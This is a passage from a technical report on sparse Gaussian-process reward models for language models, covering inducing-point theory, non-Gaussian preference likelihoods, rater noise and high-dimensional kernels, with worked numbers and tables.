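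With enough inducing variables, 95 percent intervals cover the true function 99.4 percent of the time if it is smoother than the prior. Coverage exceeds 95 percent because the posterior variance includes both noise and the bias from smoothing. When the true function is smoother than the prior, the bias becomes negligible, and the noise accounts for only half the variance. If the two are equally smooth, coverage can be anywhere from just above zero to 99.4 percent, depending on the true function. If the true function is rougher than the prior, coverage tends to zero for some functions.

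Again, the KL divergence need not vanish. When both smoothnesses are 1, the theorem requires $M$ to grow faster than $N^{1/2}$, but the divergence keeps growing unless $M$ reaches about $N^{2/3}$. For $N = 100{,}000$, these powers are about 316 and 2,150.

Travis and Ray simulated 90 percent intervals for the function $|x-0.5|^\alpha$ at its sharp point, $x = 0.5$. The prior had smoothness 0.5 throughout, which for the squared-exponential kernel means a lengthscale suited to functions of that smoothness.

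| Smoothness of the truth | $N$ | Brownian motion | Matérn | Squared-exponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (smoother than the prior) | 1,000 | 98% | 98% | 91% |
| 0.5 (equal) | 1,000 | 74% | 84% | 88% |
| 0.3 (rougher) | 500 | 25% | 47% | 71% |

The sparse and exact models had the same coverage to the nearest percentage point in every case, so the failures come from the prior, not the inducing variables. A reward function may have similar sharp points, where a small change in the hidden state, perhaps from one wrong digit, separates a good answer from a bad one. If the kernel is too smooth for those points, the intervals there will be too narrow, and adding inducing points will not widen them.

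### The dimension problem in numbers

The theory is encouraging for one-dimensional inputs, but a language model's hidden state has thousands of dimensions. The table applies the formulas to $N = 100{,}000$ and a smoothness of 2.5, ignoring constants. The last column gives the best possible error, $N^{-2.5/(d+5)}$, as a fraction of the error from a single observation.

| Dimension $d$ | Matérn, $N^{d/(d+5)}$ | Squared-exponential, $(\log N)^d$ | Best possible error |
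|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 12 | 0.008 |
| 5 | 316 | 202,000 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 2,150 | over $10^{10}$ | 0.15 |
| 100 | 58,000 | over $10^{100}$ | 0.76 |
| 4,096 | 98,600 | over $10^{4000}$ | 0.99 |

For the squared-exponential kernel, the formula already requires more inducing points than observations at $d = 5$. For the Matérn kernel, it requires nearly one per observation at $d = 4{,}096$. The last column shows that if the reward could vary freely in 4,096 directions, 100,000 observations would reduce the error by less than 1 percent even with an exact Gaussian process, so the approximation is not the main problem.

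The theorem requires a smoothness above $d/2$, so at a smoothness of 2.5 it covers only the first row of the Matérn column. The other rows are extrapolations. Where the theorem applies, it never requires more than $\sqrt N = 316$ inducing variables, but in 4,096 dimensions it would apply only to a reward function with a smoothness above 2,048.

The constants also matter. For 4,096 independent standard normal coordinates and a squared-exponential kernel with a lengthscale of 64 (the starting value recommended earlier for hidden states), the eigenvalue formula puts about 37 percent of the prior variance on a constant, 37 percent on linear functions of the coordinates, 18 percent on quadratic ones and 8 percent on everything else. With a noise variance of 0.1, 100,000 observations can determine nearly all of the 4,096 linear patterns but almost none of the 8.4 million quadratic ones.

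An exact Gaussian process would therefore learn a roughly linear function and keep about a quarter of its prior variance at a typical new response. About 4,100 inducing variables would capture what it learns, while 500 would leave at least 58 percent of the prior variance unexplained. With this kernel and these inputs, the intervals would be wide, and a linear head could make the same predictions.

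### The escape through low-dimensional structure

The coordinates of real hidden states depend on one another. If the states lie on a smooth, low-dimensional surface, how fast the eigenvalues decay depends on the surface's dimension and smoothness, not on the number of coordinates, as Burt and colleagues note, citing earlier work. Hidden states with 4,096 coordinates on a ten-dimensional surface would need roughly the 2,150 points in the table. Using a separate lengthscale for each coordinate can have a similar effect by removing the influence of coordinates that barely vary.

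To show that this exception applies, a developer would have to measure the eigenvalues on real hidden states. One way is to compute the kernel matrix for a few thousand responses with the fitted settings, scale its eigenvalues up to the full $N$, and count how many exceed the noise variance. Small samples underestimate the small eigenvalues and so make the data look simpler than they are, so the developer should repeat the count at several sample sizes. For comparison data, the matrix should be computed with the preference kernel.

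The sample should also include responses from the optimised policy, since these may no longer lie on the same surface as the training responses. The reward also has to vary smoothly along the surface, which cannot be checked from the eigenvalues because they depend only on the inputs and the kernel.

For a particular set of inducing points, $t$ is a more direct measure. Computing it takes about $NM^2$ operations and requires no assumption about dimension.

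### Predicting while the data arrive

The theorems so far describe a model fitted once to a fixed dataset. A reward model that guides the collection of new labels makes predictions throughout that process, so errors in its early posteriors also matter. *Fast rates in Bayesian online learning with approximate posteriors* (Ohn, 2026) studies cumulative regret over $T$ rounds. In each round the model predicts the next outcome, and its regret is the extra log loss compared with a forecaster who knows the true function.

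When the true function has smoothness $s$, an exact Gaussian process with matching eigenvalues has expected regret of order $T^{d/(d+2s)}$. Ohn proves that a sparse Gaussian process has regret of the same order if it uses at least about $T^{d/(d+2s)}$ eigenfunction features. With $T = 100{,}000$, $d = 1$ and $s = 2.5$, this means about 7 features and a total regret of about 7, ignoring constants. The number of operations per update is proportional to the square of the number of features, so the whole run takes about 5 million operations, compared with $10^{15}$ for the exact model.

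The KL divergence may grow here too. Its effect on predictions depends on the divergence multiplied by the exact posterior's largest variance in any direction. That variance shrinks as data arrive, so the same divergence affects predictions less.

The guarantee requires $s > d$ and a known $T$, because the number of features is fixed from the start. It also assumes that every input comes from the same distribution, which is not true when the policy is being trained.

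### What the theorems assume

| Result | Noise | Kernel settings | Inducing variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence (Burt and colleagues) | Gaussian | Fixed | Sampled training inputs, or eigenvectors |
| Contraction rate (Nieman and colleagues) | Gaussian | Fixed in advance to suit the truth | Eigenvectors or eigenfunctions |
| Coverage of whole functions (Nieman and colleagues) | Gaussian | Fixed in advance | Eigenfunctions |
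| Coverage at one input (Travis and Ray) | Gaussian | Fixed in advance | Eigenvectors |
| Online regret (Ohn) | Gaussian, known variance | Fixed in advance | Eigenfunctions, number fixed in advance |

Only the KL results cover ordinary inducing points. They still hold if a developer samples the points as described and then moves them by gradient ascent on the ELBO with the kernel settings fixed. They do not cover k-means centres.

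Learning the kernel settings creates a separate problem because the gap between the ELBO and the log marginal likelihood differs from one setting to another, so a small divergence at the chosen setting does not show that the choice was right. Nieman and Szabó (2025), in *Adaptive sparse variational approximations for Gaussian process regression*, prove that variational methods can reach optimal contraction rates in regression even when the data determine the settings. Coverage is harder, and Travis and Ray note that guarantees for intervals that adapt to an unknown smoothness usually require further assumptions about the true function.

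The first step of the KL proof does not hold for a Bradley-Terry likelihood. The exact posterior is then not Gaussian, so a Gaussian approximation still diverges from it even if every training input is an inducing point.

Part of the argument for regression may carry over to comparisons. The logarithm of the logistic function curves no more sharply than the log-likelihood of a Gaussian observation with noise variance 4. So if the inducing points leave variance $v$ unexplained in a reward difference, the comparison's term in the ELBO falls by at most $v/8$. This suggests that comparisons need no more inducing points than regression does, but it does not guarantee the coverage of the intervals.

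Ohn proves a regret bound that covers logistic likelihoods, but for a simpler model with an infinite list of items, each with its own unknown probability of success. The approximation updates only the first $m$ items and leaves the others at their prior, and its regret is still of the best possible order. But the items are independent under the prior, so observing one gives no information about the others, whereas a reward model depends on sharing information between similar responses.

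## Tests of the approximation when the likelihood is not Gaussian

A sparse Gaussian process fitted to comparisons makes two approximations. The data affect it only through the $M$ inducing values $u$, and it approximates the posterior over those values with a Gaussian. Adding inducing points reduces the first error but not necessarily the second.

Hensman, Matthews and colleagues (2015), in *MCMC for Variationally Sparse Gaussian Processes*, derive the best distribution over $u$ when it may take any shape:

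$$\log \hat q(u) = \mathbb{E}_{p(f \mid u)}\big[\log p(y \mid f)\big] + \log p(u) - \log C,$$

where $C$ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. If $q(u)$ is the Gaussian that an SVGP fits instead, its divergence from the exact posterior splits into two parts:

$$\underbrace{\log p(y) - \log C}_{\text{inducing points}} \;+\; \underbrace{\mathrm{KL}\big[q(u)\,\|\,\hat q(u)\big]}_{\text{Gaussian shape}}.$$

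The divergences add, but their effects on a particular interval may not, since one error can widen it while the other narrows it.

### One comparison, worked exactly

Let $g$ be the difference in reward between two responses, with prior $\mathcal{N}(0, 9)$, and let the first response win with probability $\Phi(g)$, the probit version of the Bradley-Terry model. This prior is broad: it expects about two thirds of comparisons to be at least as one-sided as 90 to 10. After one win the posterior density is

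$$p(g \mid \text{win}) = \tfrac{2}{3}\,\phi(g/3)\,\Phi(g),$$

where $\phi$ is the standard normal density. The win makes large negative values of $g$ very unlikely but gives little information about how large a positive $g$ might be, so the posterior has a long right tail. It is a skew-normal distribution.

Wu and Gardner (2026), in *Knowledge Gradient for Preference Learning*, obtain the mean of $g$ after a win in closed form from the fact that a win is the event $g + \varepsilon \ge 0$, with $\varepsilon$ standard normal. With prior mean zero and prior variance $V$, it is $\sqrt{2/\pi}\;V/\sqrt{V+1}$, which is 2.27 for $V = 9$. By symmetry, the win leaves the average of $g^2$ at 9, so the standard deviation is $\sqrt{9 - 2.27^2} = 1.96$.

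The table compares this posterior with three Gaussians. The first has the posterior's mean and standard deviation, as expectation propagation gives for a single observation. (Expectation propagation adjusts a Gaussian, one observation at a time, until its means and variances match those the true likelihood implies.) The second is the Laplace approximation. The third minimises the KL divergence, as an SVGP would with inducing points at both responses.

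| | Mean | Standard deviation | Central 95% interval | Probability that the loser is better | Probability of winning again |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 2.27 | 1.96 | −0.88 to 6.72 | 10.2% | 0.86 |
| Matched moments | 2.27 | 1.96 | −1.57 to 6.11 | 12.3% | 0.85 |
| Laplace | 1.42 | 1.67 | −1.85 to 4.69 | 19.7% | 0.77 |
| KL-optimal | 2.25 | 1.78 | −1.23 to 5.74 | 10.3% | 0.87 |

The matched Gaussian puts 2.5 percent of its probability below −1.57, where the exact posterior has only 0.5 percent. It also puts 2.5 percent above 6.11, where the exact posterior has 4.2 percent. The two errors nearly cancel, so its 95 percent interval contains 95.3 percent of the exact probability and would pass an ordinary coverage test. The KL-optimal interval contains 93 percent and the Laplace interval 88 percent.

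### When the skew goes away

Repeating a comparison reduces the skew only if both responses sometimes win. The next table uses the same prior and assumes independent labels. Skewness is the average cubed deviation from the mean divided by the cube of the standard deviation, and is zero for a Gaussian.

| Wins for the first response | Posterior mean | Standard deviation | Skewness |
|---|---|---|---|
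| 1 of 1 | 2.27 | 1.96 | 0.67 |
| 3 of 4 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.21 |
| 12 of 16 | 0.68 | 0.34 | 0.11 |
| 4 of 4 | 2.99 | 1.73 | 0.88 |

Quadrupling the number of comparisons roughly halves the skewness when the results are mixed. If the results are unanimous, more comparisons increase the skewness, because each further win only raises the lower limit on $g$.

The prior matters as much as the number of labels. With a prior standard deviation of 0.5 instead of 3, the skewness after one win is only 0.02. Nickisch and Rasmussen (2008) make a similar point in *Approximations for Binary Gaussian Process Classification*, where they argue that noisy labels imply a small kernel variance, which makes the posterior close to Gaussian, so the choice of approximation hardly matters. Human preferences about tone may be noisy enough for this to apply, but comparisons between correct and incorrect proofs probably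 are not.

However, the kernel variance has to be learned, and the Gaussian approximation biases it. In the example, the exact marginal likelihood of one win is 0.5 (log −0.693) for every prior variance, because the prior is symmetric. The best ELBO is −0.737 at a variance of 9 and approaches −0.693 as the variance shrinks to zero. Maximising the ELBO would therefore shrink the reward differences, even though the data provide no evidence for a smaller variance. Too few inducing points would presumably also push the kernel variance down, so the two errors can compound.

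### Controlled comparisons on classification

The best-controlled tests use two-class classification, which has the same likelihood as preference learning once the preference kernel has turned each pair into a single input. *Assessing Approximate Inference for Binary Gaussian Process Classification* (Kuss and Rasmussen, 2005) compares the Laplace approximation and expectation propagation with Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a sampling method that becomes exact in long runs. It uses Gaussian processes without inducing points, so any disagreement with MCMC comes from approximating the posterior as Gaussian.

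One task was to separate handwritten 3s from 5s, using 767 training images of 256 pixels each. With the kernel settings fixed, expectation propagation agreed very well with MCMC on both training and test images, while the Laplace approximation gave probabilities too close to one half. For one image, Laplace gave about 18 percent for a class to which expectation propagation gave less than 0.1 percent, and the MCMC samples supported the smaller figure.

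They then used each method to choose its own kernel settings and ran tenfold cross-validation on six datasets. The information score measures the quality of the probabilities in bits. It is about 1 for perfect, confident predictions with balanced classes and 0 for guessing from the class frequencies.

| Dataset | Error rate, Laplace | Error rate, expectation propagation | Information, Laplace | Information, expectation propagation |
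|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crabs | 2.0% | 2.0% | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| Sonar | 15.4% | 13.9% | 0.44 | 0.54 |
| Ionosphere | 8.8% | 8.0% | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| Digits, 3 or 5 | 2.3% | 2.2% | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Breast cancer | 3.2% | 3.2% | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Diabetes | 22.8% | 22.6% | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The two methods made the same number of mistakes on the Crabs dataset, but the Laplace probabilities carried a quarter less information. The predicted class depends only on the sign of the mean, which Laplace usually gets right.

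Laplace's approximation gives poor probabilities because it centres its Gaussian on the posterior's peak and so underestimates how large the function values are. Each label downweights the half of the prior that disagrees with it. The peak of the resulting posterior stays near the origin, but in hundreds of dimensions most of the probability lies far from the peak. Kuss and Rasmussen illustrated this with a 767-dimensional Gaussian restricted to positive values. Its peak was at zero and its mean was not, yet the distribution of any single coordinate looked very close to Gaussian. A Gaussian with the right means and variances can therefore describe individual predictions well even when the joint posterior is strongly skewed.

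Nickisch and Rasmussen extended the comparison to seven approximations, including the KL-optimal Gaussian, which is equivalent to an SVGP with an inducing point at every input. They combined six datasets, two likelihoods and eight kernels into 96 trials, and scored each method at its best point on a 16-by-16 grid of kernel settings. Expectation propagation and the KL method never fell below the seven methods' average information score, while Laplace fell below it in 31 trials. In their implementations, expectation propagation took about 10 times as long as Laplace, the KL method 150 times and MCMC more than 500 times.

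On a strongly non-Gaussian version of the digits task, the KL method slightly overestimated the size of the means and underestimated the variances, so its predictions were slightly overconfident. Its best information score was still 0.01 bits higher than expectation propagation's. Errors in the mean $\mu$ and variance $v$ can cancel because a probit prediction depends only on $\mu/\sqrt{1+v}$, so a good information score is weak evidence that $v$ is right.

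Scoring each method at its best kernel settings also hides the difficulty of finding those settings. The KL method's bound agreed poorly with its information score, and Nickisch and Rasmussen call it problematic to choose settings by that bound. Kuss and Rasmussen had found the same problem with a similar bound. The settings that maximised it gave worse predictions than those that maximised expectation propagation's estimate of the marginal likelihood. This is a concern for SVGPs, which normally learn their kernels by maximising such a bound. A developer could instead choose the kernel variance by held-out log-likelihood.

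### Sampling the inducing values

Hensman and colleagues remove the error from the Gaussian approximation by drawing samples from $\hat q(u)$, so only the inducing-point error remains. They first fit an ordinary SVGP to place the inducing points, then sample $u$ and the kernel settings together.

Hensman and colleagues compared the Gaussian approximation with sampling on an image-classification dataset with 18 input dimensions, about 1,000 training examples and ten random splits. Sampling gave consistently better test log-likelihoods only when the number of inducing points, $M$, was large enough. With fewer, the two methods did about equally well, which suggests that the inducing-point error dominates there. Sampling's gains were larger with a separate lengthscale for each input dimension than with a shared one. Hensman and colleagues suspect that the extra gain came from accounting for uncertainty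 about the lengthscales, which a single best value ignores. If so, the gap between the methods overstates the harm from the Gaussian shape alone.

Each gradient used in sampling takes about as much computation as one step with the collapsed bound. With 100,000 observations and 500 inducing points, drawing 10,000 samples with ten gradients each would take about 650 times as much computation as the minibatch fit described earlier. Sampling is practical as an occasional check on a subset of the comparisons, but not for routine training of a reward model.

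### The exact posterior for preferences

The exact posterior is also known for probit comparisons. Each comparison is equivalent to an inequality, as in the one-comparison example, so the posterior is a Gaussian process conditioned on a list of inequalities. This is a skew Gaussian process, meaning that its values at any set of inputs follow a multivariate skew-normal distribution. Benavoli and Azzimonti describe how to sample from it without rejecting any draws.

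Two one-dimensional experiments compare the exact posterior with Gaussian approximations under identical kernel settings. In *Preferential Bayesian optimisation with Skew Gaussian Processes* (2020), the Laplace approximation heavily underestimated both the mean and the range of plausible values at some inputs, even with kernel settings that maximised the Laplace marginal likelihood. *A unified framework for closed-form nonparametric regression, classification, preference and mixed problems* (2020) added expectation propagation to the comparison, using 45 preferences among 25 points. The exact posterior for the difference between two function values was strongly skewed, and neither approximation was accurate.

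That seems to contradict the excellent results for expectation propagation on digits. The results probably differ because each point took part in fewer than four comparisons on average, so a few inequalities shaped each difference, whereas many correlated labels contributed to each value in the digit data. *Skew Gaussian Processes for Classification* (2020) reports an intermediate case, in which the exact posterior was visibly skewed but expectation propagation usually covered it better than Laplace did. Reward data may resemble the sparse example for rare types of response, where uncertainty matters most.

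The exact method does not scale to a typical reward dataset because the posterior density includes a multivariate normal probability with one dimension per comparison. *DT-PBO* (2025), which learns preferences with decision trees, describes the posterior as computationally intractable. The exact method also requires Gaussian noise in the choices, whereas the Bradley-Terry model corresponds to Gumbel noise.

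Wu and Gardner fit an SVGP with at most 200 inducing points, then use the exact formula for only one step, to calculate how the SVGP's mean would change after each possible answer to the next comparison. This helps choose what to label, but the calculation starts from an approximate posterior and inherits its errors.

### Labels that break the model

Every test so far assumes that the likelihood is correct. When it is wrong, more data can make the intervals worse, because they shrink around the wrong function or faster than they should. With one parameter and plenty of data, the posterior variance is about $1/H$, where $H$ is the curvature of the log-likelihood at its peak. The variance of the estimate across repeated datasets is $J/H^2$, where $J$ is the variance of the log-likelihood's slope. $J = H$ when the likelihood is correct. If $J$ is larger than $H$, the posterior is overconfident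 even when a sampler computes it perfectly.

Disagreement among raters can make the intervals too narrow. Suppose 100 raters each label ten nearly identical pairs, and each rater votes the same way every time, with 70 percent of the population favouring the first response. The model treats the 1,000 labels as independent, but there are only 100 independent votes, so $J = 10H$ and the intervals are 3.2 times too narrow. A nominal 95 percent interval would then contain the true share less than half the time. Giving each rater a separate reward offset would address this, provided the dataset records who gave each label.

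Disagreement also changes what the reward means. Fang and colleagues point out that a Bradley-Terry model can represent a split vote only by shrinking the difference in reward. A 70–30 split gives a difference of 0.85 whether all raters find the responses similar or two camps hold strong opposite views. In both cases the model predicts the right probability for a random rater but gets the uncertainty about any particular person's preference wrong.

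The Bradley-Terry model has no outcome for ties, so developers must drop them, split them or change the likelihood. If raters call a pair tied 60 percent of the time, prefer the first response 30 percent and the second 10 percent, dropping the ties gives a reward difference of 1.10. Splitting them, with half a win to each response, gives 0.41. Benavoli and Azzimonti describe a likelihood with a "just noticeable difference", a threshold below which people cannot tell two options apart.

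Some apparent ties are conflicts between criteria, as when one answer is clearer and the other more complete. Benavoli, Azzimonti and Piga (2023), in *Learning Choice Functions with Gaussian Processes*, handle these with several reward functions and let a person keep every option that no other option beats on all of them. The posterior is then no longer a skew Gaussian process. The Laplace approximation also fails, because swapping two reward functions leaves the likelihood unchanged. They therefore use variational inference.

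AI judges can have the opposite problem, which is too little randomness. A judge that always gives the same answer to the same question provides only one piece of information, no matter how often a developer asks. A model that treats four identical answers as independent would move from the first row of the skewness table to the last, and its estimated probability that the losing response is better would fall from 10 percent to 0.6 percent with no new evidence. A developer can easily remove exact repeats, but a judge's systematic biases also recur across different pairs.

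Assuming too much noise causes a milder problem. In one of Wu and Gardner's test cases, the comparisons were deterministic, but their method assumed noise with a standard deviation of 1. It treated comparisons between similar options as uninformative and avoided them, and it ended slightly further from the best option than a rival method that assumed no noise (0.0191 against 0.0182).

When a value model is trained on pass-or-fail rewards, the noise depends on the value. A task with a 50 percent chance of success has an outcome variance of 0.25, and one with a 1 percent chance has a variance of 0.01. If half the tasks are of each kind, a Gaussian likelihood with constant noise learns a variance of about 0.13. With plentiful data, its standard deviations are about 28 percent too small for the tasks with a 50 percent chance and 3.6 times too large for those with a 1 percent chance. In Nickisch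 and Rasmussen's trials, the method that treated class labels as ordinary numbers scored below average in 92 of 96. A logistic likelihood corrects the noise model, but tasks that always succeed or always fail produce the same skew as unanimous comparisons.

Occasional extreme returns distort the mean more. With a prior variance of 1 and a noise variance of 0.25, a single observed return of 10 moves a Gaussian process's mean to 8 and lowers its variance to 0.20, the same variance an ordinary observation would give. A heavy-tailed Student-t likelihood with three degrees of freedom and the same scale puts the posterior peak at 0.41, because it treats the observation as a probable outlier. With this likelihood the posterior can have several peaks, which is impossible with probit and logistic likelihoods, so a Gaussian approximation needs checking again. *Approximate Inference for Robust Gaussian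 Process Regression* (Kuss, Pfingsten and colleagues, 2005) checks expectation propagation against MCMC in this setting.

### Which errors matter for which use

The Gaussian shape matters little for ranking responses by expected reward. All three Gaussians in the worked example rank the winner higher, and the classification studies found similar error rates across methods. Choosing what to label also requires ranking the uncertainties, and similar error rates do not show that this ranking is correct. A wrong likelihood is a greater danger to both rankings, because duplicated votes or dropped ties can affect some kinds of response more than others.

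The Laplace approximation is not accurate enough for win probabilities. Expectation propagation and the KL-optimal Gaussian were both accurate in the classification tests, so an SVGP is a reasonable choice if the developer checks its kernel variance on held-out comparisons. Those comparisons should come from different raters than the training data, or they will share its dependence and hide the overconfidence.

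Penalties that subtract a multiple of the standard deviation depend on $v$ directly, so errors in the mean and variance no longer cancel. In the example, the KL-optimal standard deviation is 9 percent too small and the Laplace one is 15 percent too small. A penalty based on a lower bound also depends on the tail, which even the matched Gaussian gets wrong. For the winner's lead over the loser, its 2.5 percent point is −1.57 instead of −0.88, so the bound is too cautious. For the loser's lead over the winner, it is −6.11 instead of −6.72, so the bound is not cautious enough. A developer who relies on such bounds should compare them with samples from the exact posterior on small subsets of the data, especially where the labels are few or unanimous.

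## Tests on high-dimensional inputs and learned features

The squared-exponential kernel depends only on the distance between two hidden states. In theory, when the states have thousands of dimensions, a few hundred or thousand inducing points are enough only if the states lie near a surface of much lower dimension. We need experiments to determine whether they do, and whether the resulting variance can be used to distinguish familiar responses from unfamiliar ones.

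### Distances between random vectors

Two random vectors with $d$ independent standard normal coordinates are about $\sqrt{2d}$ apart, as in the recipe for frozen features. The squared distance has a standard deviation of $2\sqrt{2d}$, so the distance has a standard deviation of only about 1 for any large $d$. At $d = 4{,}096$, the distance is 90.5, give or take 1. Among 1,000 training vectors, the closest one to a new vector is typically 87.7 away, only 3 percent closer than average.

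The table shows the approximate posterior variances that a Gaussian process gives for these distances after 1,000 observations, with prior variance 1 and noise variance 0.1. The unusual input is a random vector with every coordinate doubled. The approximation uses the fact that so few observations can inform only the constant and linear parts of the function.

| Lengthscale | Correlation with the nearest training point | Correlation with an average one | Posterior variance, ordinary new input | Posterior variance, unusual input |
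|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 32 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| 64 | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.59 | 0.97 |
| 128 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.19 | 0.58 |
| 640 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.04 |

A short lengthscale leaves the variance near its prior value at every new input, while a long one makes it low even at the unusual input. As the lengthscale increases from 32 to 128, the variance at an ordinary input falls from 0.98 to 0.19, so a moderate error in the lengthscale changes every interval the model produces.

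The unusual input stands out at lengthscales of 64 and 128 only because its vector has a larger norm than the others. Language models that normalise the final hidden state remove that difference. If the coordinates were also independent, all new inputs would be about equally far from the data and no lengthscale could separate them. Real hidden states have more structure than random vectors. A developer can check how much more by dividing each held-out response's distance to its nearest training response by its average distance to all of them. A ratio close to 1 is a bad sign because it means the nearest training response is barely closer than the average one.

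### Lengthscales that grow with dimension

Most evidence that ordinary Gaussian processes can work in high dimensions comes from Bayesian optimisation, which searches for the best input to a function that takes a lot of time or resources to evaluate. It fits a Gaussian process to past evaluations and uses it to help choose the next input to try. For years, researchers thought the method was limited to about 20 dimensions.

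Hvarfner, Hellsten and Nardi (2024), in *Vanilla Bayesian Optimization Performs Great in High Dimensions*, traced the failures to the lengthscale. Their inputs lie in a cube with sides of length 1, where the average squared distance between random points is $D/6$ in $D$ dimensions. At a fixed lengthscale of 0.5, two points at that distance have a correlation of 0.14 for $D = 6$ and 0.0003 for $D = 24$. In 24 dimensions, 5,000 evenly spread points still looked independent to the model. Hvarfner and colleagues therefore gave each lengthscale a prior that shifts with the dimension:

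$$\log \ell_i \sim \mathcal{N}\big(\sqrt2 + \tfrac12 \log D,\; 3\big).$$

The most probable lengthscale under this prior is about $0.2\sqrt D$, which keeps the correlation at the average distance near 0.14 in any dimension. The data can still lengthen or shorten individual lengthscales. Using this prior is a small change, but it gave the best results on three of five practical problems with 124 to 6,392 dimensions, ahead of methods designed for high dimensions.

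A good starting value for the lengthscales can provide much of the prior's benefit. Papenmeier, Poloczek and Nardi (2025), in *Understanding High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization*, fitted lengthscales by maximum likelihood without a prior. When the lengthscales started at 0.69, a common default, the gradient vanished on problems with 888 and 6,392 dimensions, so the lengthscales never changed and the search explored about as widely as random guessing. They matched the scaled prior's performance by starting at $\sqrt{D}/10$ and sampling some candidates near the best points so far.

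Lengthscales that grow faster than $\sqrt D$ would leave a prior over nearly constant functions. *We Still Don't Understand High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization* (Doumont, Fan and colleagues, 2025) instead tested linear functions, the smoothest functions that are not constant. An ordinary linear kernel did badly because its variance grows away from the centre, which drives the search into the corners of the cube. When the inputs were mapped onto a sphere, the linear kernel matched the best methods on problems with 60 to 6,392 dimensions, and adding polynomial terms up to the fifth order made almost no difference. This fits the earlier calculation for 4,096 independent coordinates, in which a Gaussian process with a lengthscale of 64 learned a roughly linear function. These results are a reason to include a Bayesian linear head in every reward-model comparison.

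### Why a successful search is weak evidence about the variance

The main measure in these studies is the best value a method finds, but a search can find good values even when its intervals are badly calibrated. Suppose a search evaluates the point where the mean plus two standard deviations is highest. If every standard deviation were half its correct size and the multiplier were four instead of two, the search would choose the same points, but a nominal 95 percent interval would contain the true value only 67 percent of the time.

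Papenmeier and colleagues attribute success at around 1,000 dimensions to searching near the best points so far rather than to a well-fitted model. They also warn that two popular test problems have a simple structure that favours long lengthscales. In a 50-dimensional simulation with a true lengthscale of 1, they fitted the lengthscale with a conventional prior that did not scale with dimension. After 1,000 observations the estimate was still at the prior's peak of one third, so the data had hardly influenced the setting that matters most for the variance.

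Doumont and colleagues tested prediction separately from search. They trained models on 400 points spread over the whole space and predicted 100 others. The squared-exponential kernel was generally more accurate than the linear one, but the difference disappeared when they repeated the test on points that a search had chosen. A model can therefore predict poorly over most of the space without harming the search, which visits only a small part of it.

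The most extreme case comes from Doumont, Christie and colleagues (2026), whose software package *BO-Arena* contains checked implementations of the leading methods. They found no compelling evidence that any more complex model beats the Gaussian process with scaled lengthscales. They also ran that model on problems with about 20,000 evaluations, fitting it to only the latest 100, and it competed well with a sparse variational method that used all the data. The sparse method lacked the scaled prior, so this was not a clean test of inducing points. But the search worked even though a model that has discarded 99.5 percent of its observations has the wrong variance almost everywhere outside the search's recent path.

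Hvarfner and colleagues also fix the prior variance at 1 after standardising the observed values, because the fitted variance tends to shrink as the search keeps choosing closely correlated points. This is sensible for a search, but in a reward model a convention rather than the data would set the overall width of the intervals.

### How a deep kernel overfits

A deep kernel could avoid the problem of equal distances by learning features in which distance is meaningful. But it can also overfit, as described earlier, if the network raises the marginal likelihood by moving the training points together.

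Suppose 100 inputs have random labels, half $+1$ and half $-1$. If the features make all the inputs uncorrelated, the best log marginal likelihood is $-142$. The network could instead memorise the labels by mapping the 50 positive inputs to one point and the 50 negative inputs to another point far away. With a kernel variance of 1 and a noise variance of 0.01, the log marginal likelihood is then 129, and it rises without limit as the noise variance shrinks. The posterior variance at each of the two points is 0.0002. The model therefore predicts a label with near certainty for any new input mapped to either point, even though the training labels were random.

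With comparison data, memorising can raise the marginal likelihood only so far, because the probability of a set of outcomes cannot exceed 1. For 100 comparisons with random winners, the log marginal likelihood is $-69.3$ if the comparisons share no information. A network that maps every winner to one point and every loser to another can raise it to almost $-0.69$, so the objective still strongly favours memorising. Training usually makes a single pass through the data, which gives the network less opportunity to memorise. The risk is greater with small datasets and repeated passes, where a Gaussian process also seems most attractive.

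### Feature collapse and the attempt to preserve distances

A deep kernel that predicts well on held-out data can still underestimate uncertainty on unfamiliar inputs. Training encourages the network to separate inputs with different labels, but not inputs whose differences do not affect the label. The network may therefore map an unfamiliar input to nearly the same features as a familiar one, a failure known as feature collapse. The Gaussian process receives only the features, so it gives the unfamiliar input a low variance. Adding inducing points cannot help, because the features do not distinguish the two inputs.

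In *Flow-Induced Diagonal Gaussian Processes*, Lin and colleagues report scores from a ResNet-18 image classifier with an SVGP, trained on CIFAR-100. The scores for CIFAR-10 images overlap heavily with those for CIFAR-100 images. They attribute the overlap to the Gaussian form of $q(u)$, but feature collapse would also produce it. The two datasets also resemble each other, which makes the task hard for any method.

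The usual remedy is to make the network preserve distances. Spectral normalisation divides each weight matrix by its largest singular value, so that multiplying by the matrix cannot stretch any distance. This alone does not prevent collapse, since a layer could still shrink distances to zero. The protection comes from combining it with residual layers, which add a correction $g(x)$ to their input $x$. If $g$ stretches distances by a factor of at most $c < 1$, the layer's output $h(x) = x + g(x)$ satisfies

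$$(1-c)\,\lVert x-x'\rVert \;\le\; \lVert h(x)-h(x')\rVert \;\le\; (1+c)\,\lVert x-x'\rVert.$$

The lower bound rules out a complete collapse, but it weakens with depth. Over 24 layers with $c = 0.1$, a distance can shrink to 8 percent of its original size or grow almost tenfold. In the table of random vectors, a fourfold change in lengthscale was enough to make an unfamiliar input appear familiar.

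Transformers do not satisfy the conditions for this bound. Their attention layers multiply one function of the input by another, so the output changes faster as the input grows, even with normalised weight matrices. Layer normalisation rescales each state to a fixed spread, so it maps $h$ and $2h$ to the same output. A reward model usually keeps only the last token's state, so differences elsewhere in the response affect its output only if the network has carried them into that state.

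Preserving distances in the input text might not be desirable. Suppose all pairs of different tokens are equally far apart. Take a correct 500-token solution, a wrong version that changes one digit, and a correct paraphrase that changes every token. In Euclidean distance, the paraphrase is $\sqrt{500} \approx 22$ times as far from the original as the wrong version is. If a network preserved these distances, the Gaussian process would treat the wrong version as almost identical to the original.

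Freezing a pretrained language model avoids any collapse that training it on reward labels would cause. The model learned its features by predicting text, which requires keeping many distinctions that fitting preference labels would not. However, preference data cannot restore a distinction that the frozen features lack.

### Deep Gaussian processes under distribution shift

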